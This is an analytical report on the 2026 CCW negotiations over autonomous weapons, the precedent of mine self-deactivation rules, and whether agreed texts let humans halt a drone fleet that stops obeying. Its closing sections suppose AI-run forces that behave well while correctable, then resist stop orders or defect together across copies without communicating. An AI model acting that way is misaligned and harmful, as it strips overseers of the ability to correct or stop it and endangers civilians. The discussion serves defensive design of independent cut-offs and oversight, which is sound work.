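| Main proposal at the conference | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year | 20 |

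European governments differed on the pace of negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Ireland backed the one-year deadline. Norway and Switzerland had co-sponsored a 2025 paper that called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying a protocol or a deadline.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument. India and Pakistan both belong to it, but the movement's paper does not reliably indicate what each would accept. Pakistan told the conference that it faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". India, which had opposed the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, did not vote against the First Committee draft of 29 October 2026 that urged CCW members to move to negotiations. The five states that did were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

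China was one of nine states that abstained in that vote. In September it had argued for human control but against a uniform legal standard. A government could hold both views and still accept a protocol that left the methods of control to each state.

In its 2024 submission to the UN, Japan asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions and stressed that every country with advanced technology should take part. This reason for caution does not depend on opposing limits. 日本時事新聞 supported Japan's position because a protocol that China, North Korea, Russia and the United States declined to join would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. That would put Japan at a disadvantage, but a non-binding document would not oblige those countries to do anything either, so the argument depends on whether they would follow one voluntarily.

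### A conference without an agenda

The conference nearly failed to discuss any of this. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the annual meeting of November 2025 lasted only 31 minutes because delegates used a shortened format and skipped the general debate. In the week before the Review Conference, the CCW meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war both ended without adopting their agendas.

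*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) traced the deadlock to a dispute over the European Union. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of politicising the discussion and wanted all observers, including civil society organisations, to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party reported a breach, the whole segment would have to stop.

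Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and others objected that one delegation could override the conference president. Britain and the United States also criticised the conditions, so the United States disagreed with Russia on procedure even though both opposed binding rules.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The states did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure that week. They could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. They also dropped the introductory part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The talks on autonomous weapons still went ahead in closed meetings.

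In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office had written that consensus in the CCW had shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". The agenda dispute supports her point, because Russia could delay a decision on autonomous weapons without having to defend its position on them.

### From 42 states to 98

Support for negotiations had grown in the preceding year. In the 2025 paper that UNODA (2025) published, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026 the number had passed 70. Halfway through the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced a much higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

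The 42 states had endorsed a particular draft as a basis for negotiating "an instrument", which might or might not be binding, whereas the 98 supported a binding one. The campaign had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August, so many of the 98 probably held that view already. The rise from 42 to 98 therefore does not mean that 56 governments changed their minds in a year. But a government that takes a position while a decision is pending makes a firmer commitment than one that a campaign lists because of an old speech.

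If all 98 states are parties to the CCW, they make up 77 per cent of its membership and exceed the 65 parties needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. The mandate, however, required consensus.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for new law, and openly criticises the result. However, he describes the sequence of drafts in enough detail that other delegations could dispute it if it were wrong.

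A clear majority had supported the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates also disagreed about what a protocol would do. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

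On Friday afternoon, a draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the evening and night, the supporters of a treaty gave ground step by step:

- The "framework protocol" became an ordinary "protocol".
- The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
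- The presumption disappeared, leaving "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The 2:00 draft had already dropped the promise of a treaty. According to Løvold, Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected this was a tactic but had no way to check at 3:00 a.m.

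Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's report, attributed the failure to Russian objections, while Løvold blamed both Russia and the United States. The evidence about the last few hours of the talks mainly concerns Russia. The United States' responsibility dates from earlier and is easier to document, because it had formally asked for a non-binding text, and the majority gave up the word "protocol" partly to win its support. Even if Russia had accepted the draft at 2:00, the instrument's legal status would still have been undecided.

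A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal. The states in Geneva removed the verb that implied a treaty from their mandate, along with the noun that would have guaranteed one.

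### The terms of the mandate

The conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the expert group two years. According to 日本時事新聞, the group must draw up by consensus an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. The group must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify and further develop it.

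The group must also recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet in Geneva for ten days a year, beginning with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the annual meeting of states parties on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. The conference also approved one more full-time post in the office that supports the convention.

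Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on only "a set of elements of an instrument". It will now have 20 days over two years to turn those elements into a complete text and settle its legal status. Every other proposal in the table allowed more meeting time.

The conference formally endorsed the September elements, so the group has an agreed starting point. The Japanese report also shows that the September deletions did not remove the deactivation measure, which had been in doubt. Its list of measures for complying with IHL includes enabling the weapon to be deactivated or neutralised as far as possible. That qualifier is similar to the one the United States had proposed.

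The group's recommendation on legal status will also require consensus, so any state can block a recommendation for or against a protocol. The group could therefore complete a text in 2028 without agreeing on whether it should be binding. Even if the group recommended a protocol, the states parties would still need consensus to adopt one.

### Progress or an empty agreement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some negotiators were more modest, telling Foulkes (2026), who reported for NPR, that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work.

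The change from elements to an instrument supports this view, as does the deadline, because the American plan would have postponed the final report until the next review conference in 2031. For the first time in 13 years of discussion, states have also instructed the group to answer the question of legal status by a fixed date. Governments that want a treaty can use the two years to draft its provisions, since the mandate does not forbid the group to write text suitable for a protocol.

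Critics focused mainly on what supporters had given up. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Stop Killer Robots described it as a "watered-down mandate". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result cast doubt on the CCW itself as a place for negotiations.

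The agreement does require a text and a report, but its supporters cannot point to any concession by Russia or the United States on whether the rules should be binding. The group also has to consider whether the law needs further development, which lets both governments repeat that it does not. The mandate creates an opportunity to draft a treaty, but an opponent can still block one as easily as before.

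Delay also does harm that diplomats cannot undo in 2028. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Foulkes that autonomous weapons were likely to spread because even individuals and criminal groups could buy or build some of them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". If armies buy many autonomous weapons in the meantime, governments will have to decide whether new requirements apply to equipment they already own.

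### Since the conference

On 21 November the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, although it considered the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal. It repeated its call for a treaty and referred to signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. This concern is close to the problem of a defecting system. The expert group could address it without a new mandate, because the group must consider practical measures and the endorsed elements already include deactivation.

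Three days later the ICRC's president took the issue to the UN Security Council. According to the title of her statement, no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Russia and the United States each have a veto there too.

Some advocates want governments to leave the CCW. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Neither speaks for a government, and a parallel process would need at least one state willing to host and lead it.

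## Mine treaties that require weapons to switch themselves off

The mine treaties offer a model for what a rule on autonomous weapons could contain and how to negotiate one. Since 1907, binding law has required some weapons to become harmless on their own. People who lay mines, like users of some autonomous weapons, often cannot disarm them from a distance.

### Drifting mines and the one-hour rule

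In 1907 governments agreed on the eighth Hague Convention to protect shipping from contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Under Article 1, a state may lay unanchored mines only if they are built to become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so when they miss their target.

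The one-hour limit for unanchored mines starts when human control ends, which makes it an unusually close precedent for weapons that nobody can command. In practice, the hour starts almost as soon as the mine is in the water. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, notes that a state typically has no control over a drifting mine after deploying it. The mine therefore needs only a timer, not a device to detect that control has ended. In an anchored mine, the cable's tension can hold a switch closed, so that the mine disarms when the cable slackens.

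The convention had serious gaps. It applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it, so one non-member in the war freed all the others from its rules, and it has never strictly applied in any war since. States that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules covered only contact mines, not modern ones that sense a ship without touching it. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both world wars had amply shown that the rules were insufficient.

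Some lawyers now think that the Hague rules have become customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the convention. The question became urgent in 2026, when Iran reportedly mined the Strait of Hormuz. According to US officials, small boats laid the mines in the dark without mapping them, and some drifted away. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* argued that Iran had broken the Hague rules by failing to protect and warn peaceful shipping, and that it could no longer find and remove all its mines. A built-in mechanism is most useful in this situation, because a mine that switches itself off when it breaks loose is safe for passing ships even if the navy that laid it kept no records.

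### The 1996 standard for landmines

The CCW's members wrote much more exact rules for landmines in 1996. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) defines three ways for a mine to stop working by itself. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine automatically. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable, for example by breaking the firing circuit, but leaves the explosive in place. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. Self-deactivation makes a good backup because, unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on a mechanism acting at the right moment.

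The protocol's Technical Annex sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. If an aircraft drops 1,000 of them, no more than 10 per cent, or 100 mines, may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one may still function as a mine after 120 days. If 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup, a battery that runs down, must disable at least 99 of them by day 120. A manufacturer with a better self-destruction mechanism can use a less reliable backup. If only 50 mines remain after day 30, the batteries in 2 per cent of them, or one mine, can outlast the 120-day deadline.

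Multiplying the two failure rates (10 per cent of 1,000, then 1 per cent of those) gives the right answer only if the mechanisms fail independently. A fault that kept the timer from running might also keep the battery from draining, and then many more mines could stay live. The drafters dealt with this by applying the limit of one in a thousand to both mechanisms "in combination", so the mine as a whole has to meet it, but they did not prescribe a test.

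The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a fenced and monitored area. The protocol sets no figures for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them only "to the extent feasible" to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, so that they stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. When the United States proposed wording from this protocol for autonomous weapons in September 2026, it chose the formula for anti-vehicle mines, which is much looser.

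The protocol also restricts mines that endanger the people trying to remove them. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the explosive when somebody tampers with the mine. States may not use a self-deactivating mine if this device can still work after the mine has deactivated. They also may not use any mine with a mechanism specifically designed to explode it when an ordinary mine detector comes near. Anti-handling devices remain legal while the mine is live, and the drafters were thinking of features that engineers add on purpose. Still, these binding rules prohibit weapons that work against the people making them safe, as a defecting system might.

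### Who accepted the standard, and when

The governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted these rules. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 107 parties to *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Their acceptance weakens the argument that armed forces cannot accept a numerical limit on how often a weapon fails to switch itself off. But the United States gave up little, since it already had mines with timers and with batteries meant to run out within 120 days.

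A state could put off the self-destruction and self-deactivation rules for its existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine did so, as did Belarus for hand-laid mines, while Hungary expressly declined. During the delay, scattered mines had to meet one of the two requirements, and hand-laid mines had to at least deactivate themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow a similar delay, with similar interim requirements, for drones that armies already own.

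Verification is the protocol's weak point. Governments submit annual reports, which may cover the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and they agree to consult each other about problems. No inspector tests the mines, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a country's mines meet the limit of one in a thousand. Some of the best public evidence on failure rates comes from a war fought before the limit existed.

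### How many mines failed in Kuwait

US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon said the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99 per cent reliable, which implies about 12 failures. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compared this figure with the records of a contractor that had found 1,977 failed mines while clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield.

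The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified some of the ordnance. It noted that the contractor had reported 746 failures of the RAAM anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432 of them. That contradiction remains unresolved, but even without the RAAM mines the count is 1,231, about a hundred times the predicted total. The department offered no alternative figures, and one of its project managers, who had visited the clearance work, thought the records were accurate.

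The mines might still have met the 1996 standard. The 1,977 failed mines were 1.7 per cent of all those used, well below the 10 per cent that the protocol allows, although more must have failed in total if there were also failures in Iraq and the other six sectors. The stricter limit would have allowed about 118 working mines after 120 days, but the records do not show how many of the failed mines could still have worked. Former employees of the contractor did describe what they believed were American mines exploding without apparent cause more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

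Other American figures vary widely. The Pentagon's mine office reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left none live. According to a 1998 army manual, 2 to 5 per cent failed to self-destruct as intended, and a study in 2000 put the failure rate of RAAM mines at over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. The mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, according to field manuals, so a treaty that sets a failure rate also has to specify the conditions in which states measure it. GAO also noted that every US mine since 1970 had used the same self-destruction and self-deactivation design, so different types could share a fault.

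A self-destruct mechanism can kill people even when it works as intended. In March 2026 the United States appears to have dropped self-destructing anti-tank mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz, according to weapons experts cited in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. Iranian state television reported several deaths, and US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that the timer can set off such a mine hours or days after it lands, next to someone who does not know it is there.

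### The ban of 1997 and the states that left it

A timer shortens the period in which a mine is dangerous, but during that period either a soldier or a child can still set it off. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlaws anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off, whether or not they self-destruct. This ban is easier to check than a rule requiring timers, because an inspector who finds such a mine in an army's combat stocks does not have to measure how often its timer fails. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 parties.

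Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, with Poland's withdrawal the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, but the other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) also reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce new mines. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that lets American commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

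All five states that left the mine ban are still listed as parties to the weaker 1996 protocol. Their armies may now lay anti-personnel mines, but mines outside fenced areas must destroy or deactivate themselves within the protocol's limits. Governments that want to ban some autonomous weapons therefore have a reason to negotiate a deactivation rule as well, since it could still bind a state that later left the ban.

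### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The most useful feature of the 1996 standard is that testers can measure compliance with it. The Geneva drafts borrowed the protocol's terms, including self-neutralisation, but none of its figures. A treaty could require, for example, that no more than one drone in a thousand can still attack an hour after its mission should have ended. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row, compared with 29 for a rate below one in ten. Running 3,000 tests is affordable for mines but not for large aircraft. Engineers could test the cut-off device thousands of times by itself and the complete aircraft less often, but they might miss faults that appear only when the two work together.

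The time limit also carries over to autonomous weapons, as does the principle that the shut-off mechanism needs no signal. India and Finland objected in Geneva that operators cannot always stop a weapon in time. An enemy who jams the radio link can prevent an operator from recalling a drone, but the drone's battery will still run down. If the time limit is fixed, jamming also cannot disarm the drone early.

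The limits for mines would be far too lenient for weapons that move. A mine stays where it lands, so an army can record the place, fence it and warn people. Under the same limits, 100 of 1,000 drones could still be searching for targets after a month, possibly far from their launch site. Weapons that move would have to switch themselves off within minutes or hours, and the permitted share of failures would have to be much smaller.

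Unlike a mine, a drone has software that could interfere with its timer, so its time limit would need a separate timer that the main computer cannot reset.

Resupply is also a problem, because a mine's battery runs out only once, while a drone can recharge at an automated station and take off again. The protocol's definition requires the exhaustion to be "irreversible", so draining a rechargeable battery would not qualify. Negotiators could keep that word and require a part that runs out after a set period and that only an authorised person can replace.

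The protocol's limit also works best when mines fail independently. If each of 1,000 mines has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying live, an army can expect about one live mine in the field. If 1,000 drones run the same program, and that program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring the time limit, the expected number of failures is also one, but either all the drones stop or none do. A treaty that limited only the average failure rate would treat the two cases as equally safe.

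## Would the agreed words let humans stop a fleet that no longer obeys?

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, all running the same software, to search a long stretch of front for enemy armoured vehicles. Each drone carries four small missiles and attacks once every ten minutes. They make their first attacks at 06:00, and some hit lorries full of refugees. Headquarters orders the fleet to stop, but the drones keep attacking.

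Nobody at headquarters can tell why the fleet is ignoring the order to stop. A coding error may be blocking the order, an enemy may have hacked the drones, or the fleet may be a defecting system that works against the people trying to stop it. Engineers will want to know the cause later, but for the next half hour the officers need a way to halt the attacks that works in all three cases.

### What it takes to halt the fleet

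Before anyone can stop the fleet, someone has to notice that something is wrong. The screens at headquarters show the data the drones send, so if the software has misidentified lorries as tanks, the screens show destroyed tanks. An officer who relied on them would have as little reason for doubt as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. She would need information from another source, such as a scout or a telephone call from a village.

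A commander also needs the authority to stop the fleet. If five brigades share 1,000 drones, the commander of one brigade can probably halt only her own 200. An order to the whole fleet has to come from a general, who may want proof before he calls off an attack in the middle of a battle.

The order then has to reach the drones by a path the faulty software does not control. Normally a drone's main computer receives a message, decodes it and acts on it, so a stop order depends on the same program it is supposed to stop. Engineers could add a second receiver, wired directly to the circuit that releases the missiles. A signal to that receiver would break the circuit whatever the main computer was doing.

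If the drones have no such receiver and do not obey, people have to disable them physically. Defense One (2015) pointed out that the Patriot's operators could physically reach the system and disable it to prevent further losses, but nobody can reach a drone in flight that way. The army could try to shoot down its own drones or jam their navigation, but it has presumably built them to survive both.

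All this has to happen within ten minutes to prevent a second round of attacks. It also has to stop every drone, since any that the order doesn't reach still has three missiles. If each of the six conditions (notice, authority, a separate path, obedience or physical disabling, speed and completeness) held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the army would stop the whole fleet only about 74 per cent of the time.

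### What the texts require at each step

The table compares these conditions with the control measures in the main texts. The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and the November 2026 mandate contain no such measures.

| Condition | US directive (2023) | ICRC proposals | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Agreed text, September 2026 | Mine protocol (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Controls show the system's status | Human supervision, as far as feasible | Understandable interfaces and training | People can understand the weapon's use and effects | Not needed |
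| Someone has authority | Trained operators with deactivation procedures | A human supervisor | Responsible chain of command | Chain of command, at least in the draft of 3 September | Not needed |
| A path outside the software | Not required | Not required | Not required | No known requirement | Not needed |
| Units obey or are disabled | Ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways | Deactivation, or self-destruction with a backup | Deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism | Deactivation or neutralisation as far as possible | Self-destruction with a backup |
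| In time | Limits on mission time and area, but no deadline for a stop | "Timely", with limits on duration | "Timely", with limits on duration | No known deadline | 30 days, then 120 for the backup |
| All together | No fleet-wide test | No fleet-wide test | No fleet-wide test | No known fleet-wide test | At most one mine in 1,000 still working after 120 days |

The texts help people at headquarters most. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". An officer with a clear display and good training is more likely to notice a problem, but even a clear display can be wrong, for example by showing lorries as tanks.

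The most serious gap is the lack of a requirement for a separate path. A rule about a second receiver would have to apply at the design stage. The US directive covers "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" (edition annotated for CNAS, 2023), so it could include such a rule without a change in scope. But in Geneva, the delegations removed the references to design and development on the last night.

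They also removed more than was clear at the time. The UN released the final report on 14 September, and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Oh Se-jin, 2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared it with the June draft. The final report no longer includes the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its target or mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises the change. France's list of missing subjects had already suggested this removal. The limit on the number of engagements and the review of modified weapons are also gone.

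States disagreed over the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This provision probably came closest to covering a fleet that no longer obeys. An army whose tests had shown that its drones sometimes ignored a stop order would have found it hard to claim that it could limit their effects. According to Oh, Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that IHL requires commanders to reasonably assess the expected harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States thought the ban repeated another paragraph, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria could not understand the objections, because the ban had been in the draft for a long time and no delegation had questioned it.

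Israel's point is fair when applied to a commander who fires a missile and is unlucky. It is less persuasive when applied to a fleet that keeps attacking for half an hour, because the army chose to let it operate that long. The American point also has some merit, since weapons with uncontrollable effects remain unlawful under the general rules. But a critic now has no explicit prohibition to quote and must derive one from those rules, which a government can dispute.

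Delegates had also discussed a stricter definition of control, which Pakistan proposed in September 2025. Under it, human judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful, and human control means being able to act on the answers, including by stopping an attack already under way. By this definition, headquarters would have lost control of the drones at 06:00, however carefully it had planned their mission. The agreed phrase, "control and human judgement", does not require that reading, and Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law.

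### How many attacks a stop order prevents

The number of attacks a stop order prevents depends on when it takes effect, how many drones it stops and how many missiles they have left. Suppose each of *N* drones starts with *m* missiles, uses one per attack and has attacked *k* times when the order takes effect. If the order stops a share *p* of the drones and the rest fire all their missiles, the total number of attacks is *N* × (*k* + (1 − *p*) × (*m* − *k*)). In the imagined case, an order that stops 90 per cent of the fleet after the first round gives 1,000 × (1 + 0.1 × 3), or 1,300 attacks.

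| Stop order | Attacks with four missiles per drone | Attacks with one missile per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 90 per cent before the first round | 400 | 100 |
| Reaches 90 per cent after the first round | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Reaches 90 per cent after the second round | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| All drones ignore it | 4,000 | 1,000 |

With four missiles per drone, each ten-minute delay adds another 900 attacks, and if a shared failure makes every drone ignore the order to stop, the total is 4,000. With one missile per drone, an order given after the first round comes too late because every missile has been fired, so the total is 1,000 whether or not the fleet obeys.

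The limit works because it is physical, and other limits on a mission can work the same way. A forty-minute battery limits how long a drone can operate, and a small fuel tank limits how far a drone can fly from its base. An army can also write these limits into the drone's software, as a clock, a boundary on a digital map or a counter that blocks a second attack. Software limits are cheaper and easier to adjust, but if the software no longer responds to commands, there is little reason to expect it to enforce them.

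Restoring the limit on the number of engagements to the Geneva text would not be enough, however. The calculation comes out at 1,000 because the whole fleet carries 1,000 missiles. An army that bought 4,000 drones with one missile each could meet a limit of one engagement per weapon and still make 4,000 attacks. A rule would therefore have to limit how many missiles one program can release before people act again. Reloading is a natural point to require human action. Soldiers who fit new missiles by hand can refuse to arm a fleet that has ignored its orders, whereas an automated depot might rearm it.

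Physical limits also make drones less capable or more expensive to use. A drone with a small battery cannot wait over a road for a convoy, and four drones carrying one missile each cost more than one drone carrying four. Governments will accept these limits for some missions and refuse them for others. They might accept them more readily for drones that select their own targets than for drones whose pilots approve each shot.

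### Jamming cuts the stop order too

Radio links fail most often where armies most want autonomy. In Ukraine both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots, and many drones miss or crash after losing contact. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That gives commanders a strong reason to want software that can continue an attack without a signal, but they cannot order a drone to stop while its link is jammed.

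Use of uncrewed weapons has grown quickly. Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position with only ground robots and drones, and their robots carried out more than 22,000 missions within three months, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an AI defence centre with British support and confirmed that battlefield data was training targeting models inside Delta, the platform Ukraine uses to find and engage targets. By October 2026, Oh reported, Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other with drones that used AI.

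Autonomy in these drones often covers only the end of the flight. A pilot picks a vehicle on her screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the approach by itself if jamming cuts the link. She then cannot stop the attack during its last few seconds, just as a pilot cannot stop a homing missile after releasing it. But if a drone searches for targets by itself, jamming could leave humans unable to stop it for the whole search.

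A permission to attack that expires would be a compromise between a drone that keeps attacking without contact and one that any jammer can disarm. Headquarters would regularly renew the permission, and a drone that had not received a renewal for, say, fifteen minutes could no longer attack. Brief jamming would then do little harm, and a fleet that lost contact for good would stop attacking without a stop order. The army would have to choose the interval carefully, since the imagined fleet could make two rounds of attacks in fifteen minutes. It would also have to keep the permission in a separate circuit that the drone's main program could not bypass.

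Fibre-optic drones are another way to keep human control despite jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and that jammers cannot block. Russian and Ukrainian forces used them widely in 2025. The cable limits range, adds weight and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. But it weakens the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice except autonomy. A rule could call on states to use a protected link where practical, and to keep missions short where it is not.

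An enemy who learned the code for a separate stop signal could disarm the whole fleet at once. Armies would have to protect the code as carefully as their other secret codes, and some would prefer to do without the signal. This risk is the best practical argument against requiring an independent off switch. The argument is weaker against a fixed timer or a small magazine, because neither accepts a signal that an enemy could imitate.

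### One fault in every weapon

In a 2016 report for CNAS, Scharre asked what makes human control effective, rather than what makes it morally meaningful. He argued that operators must be able to predict what a system will do where they use it, and to correct it when it does something else. The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system runs from the start of the failure until operators correct it.

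An autonomous weapon, unlike one that waits for approval of each attack, could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Scharre worried most that other weapons of the same type would share the fault, so a whole fleet might attack friendly forces at the same time. He named hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected conditions in the environment and software errors as possible causes. Better testing would make such accidents rarer, but he argued that nobody can rule them out in complex systems whose parts interact quickly.

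His argument holds even if no system resists its operators. A fleet could make all 4,000 attacks because a bad update had broken the code that handles stop orders. Such software errors are common, and armies copy software across a fleet because identical weapons are cheaper to maintain and easier to train on.

In the imagined fleet, too, an average failure rate would not show whether the drones fail together. If each of the 1,000 drones has an independent 10 per cent chance of ignoring an order given after the first round, the total will almost always lie between 1,200 and 1,400 attacks, with an average of 1,300. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them ignore the order and otherwise all obey, the average is still 1,300, but the fleet has a 90 per cent chance of making 1,000 attacks and a 10 per cent chance of making 4,000.

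Armies can reduce this risk by using different software in different parts of a fleet. If half the drones ran a second program and only the first program failed, the total would be 2,500 attacks. The army would pay for two programs, and the chance that at least one had a fault would roughly double, so it would accept more partial failures in exchange for fewer complete ones. The two programs could still fail together if they shared a component or were trained on the same data. Separate software is most valuable in the device that cuts off the weapon, because that device is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

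Records could also help humans decide whether to ground one drone or the whole fleet. During the September session, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. After the first wrong attack, engineers could use such records to find out whether one drone had a damaged camera or every drone had the same faulty program. The final text no longer mentions traceability. Moon A-young of the South Korean group PEACEMOMO told Oh that this weakens the basis for working out what went wrong after an accident.

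Defense One compared a mass failure of weapons with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading drove American share prices down within minutes. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own system paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. The pause worked regardless of what the trading programs did, because they could not trade on an exchange that had stopped taking orders. A cut-off wired to a drone's missile rack would similarly prevent a launch regardless of what the drone's software did.

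### Could AI-run forces defect together?

Shared failure is more worrying when AI systems can plan. Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, made the general argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these systems would behave well as long as people could correct or replace them for behaving badly. As people handed over more tasks, they would eventually become unable to recover if many systems failed at once. A shock such as a war might then cause a few systems to fail, and the disruption would make it harder to correct the others, so more would fail.

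The argument applies to armed forces with little change. An army can shoot down a single drone that refuses its orders. If related AI systems directed most of the drones, the air defences and the supply depots, a joint refusal might leave nobody able to respond. Human plotters have to recruit each other, and any of them may report the plot. Copies of one program could act alike without communicating, because each would make the same decision in the same situation. An army that relied on some of its machines to stop the others would then have no protection.

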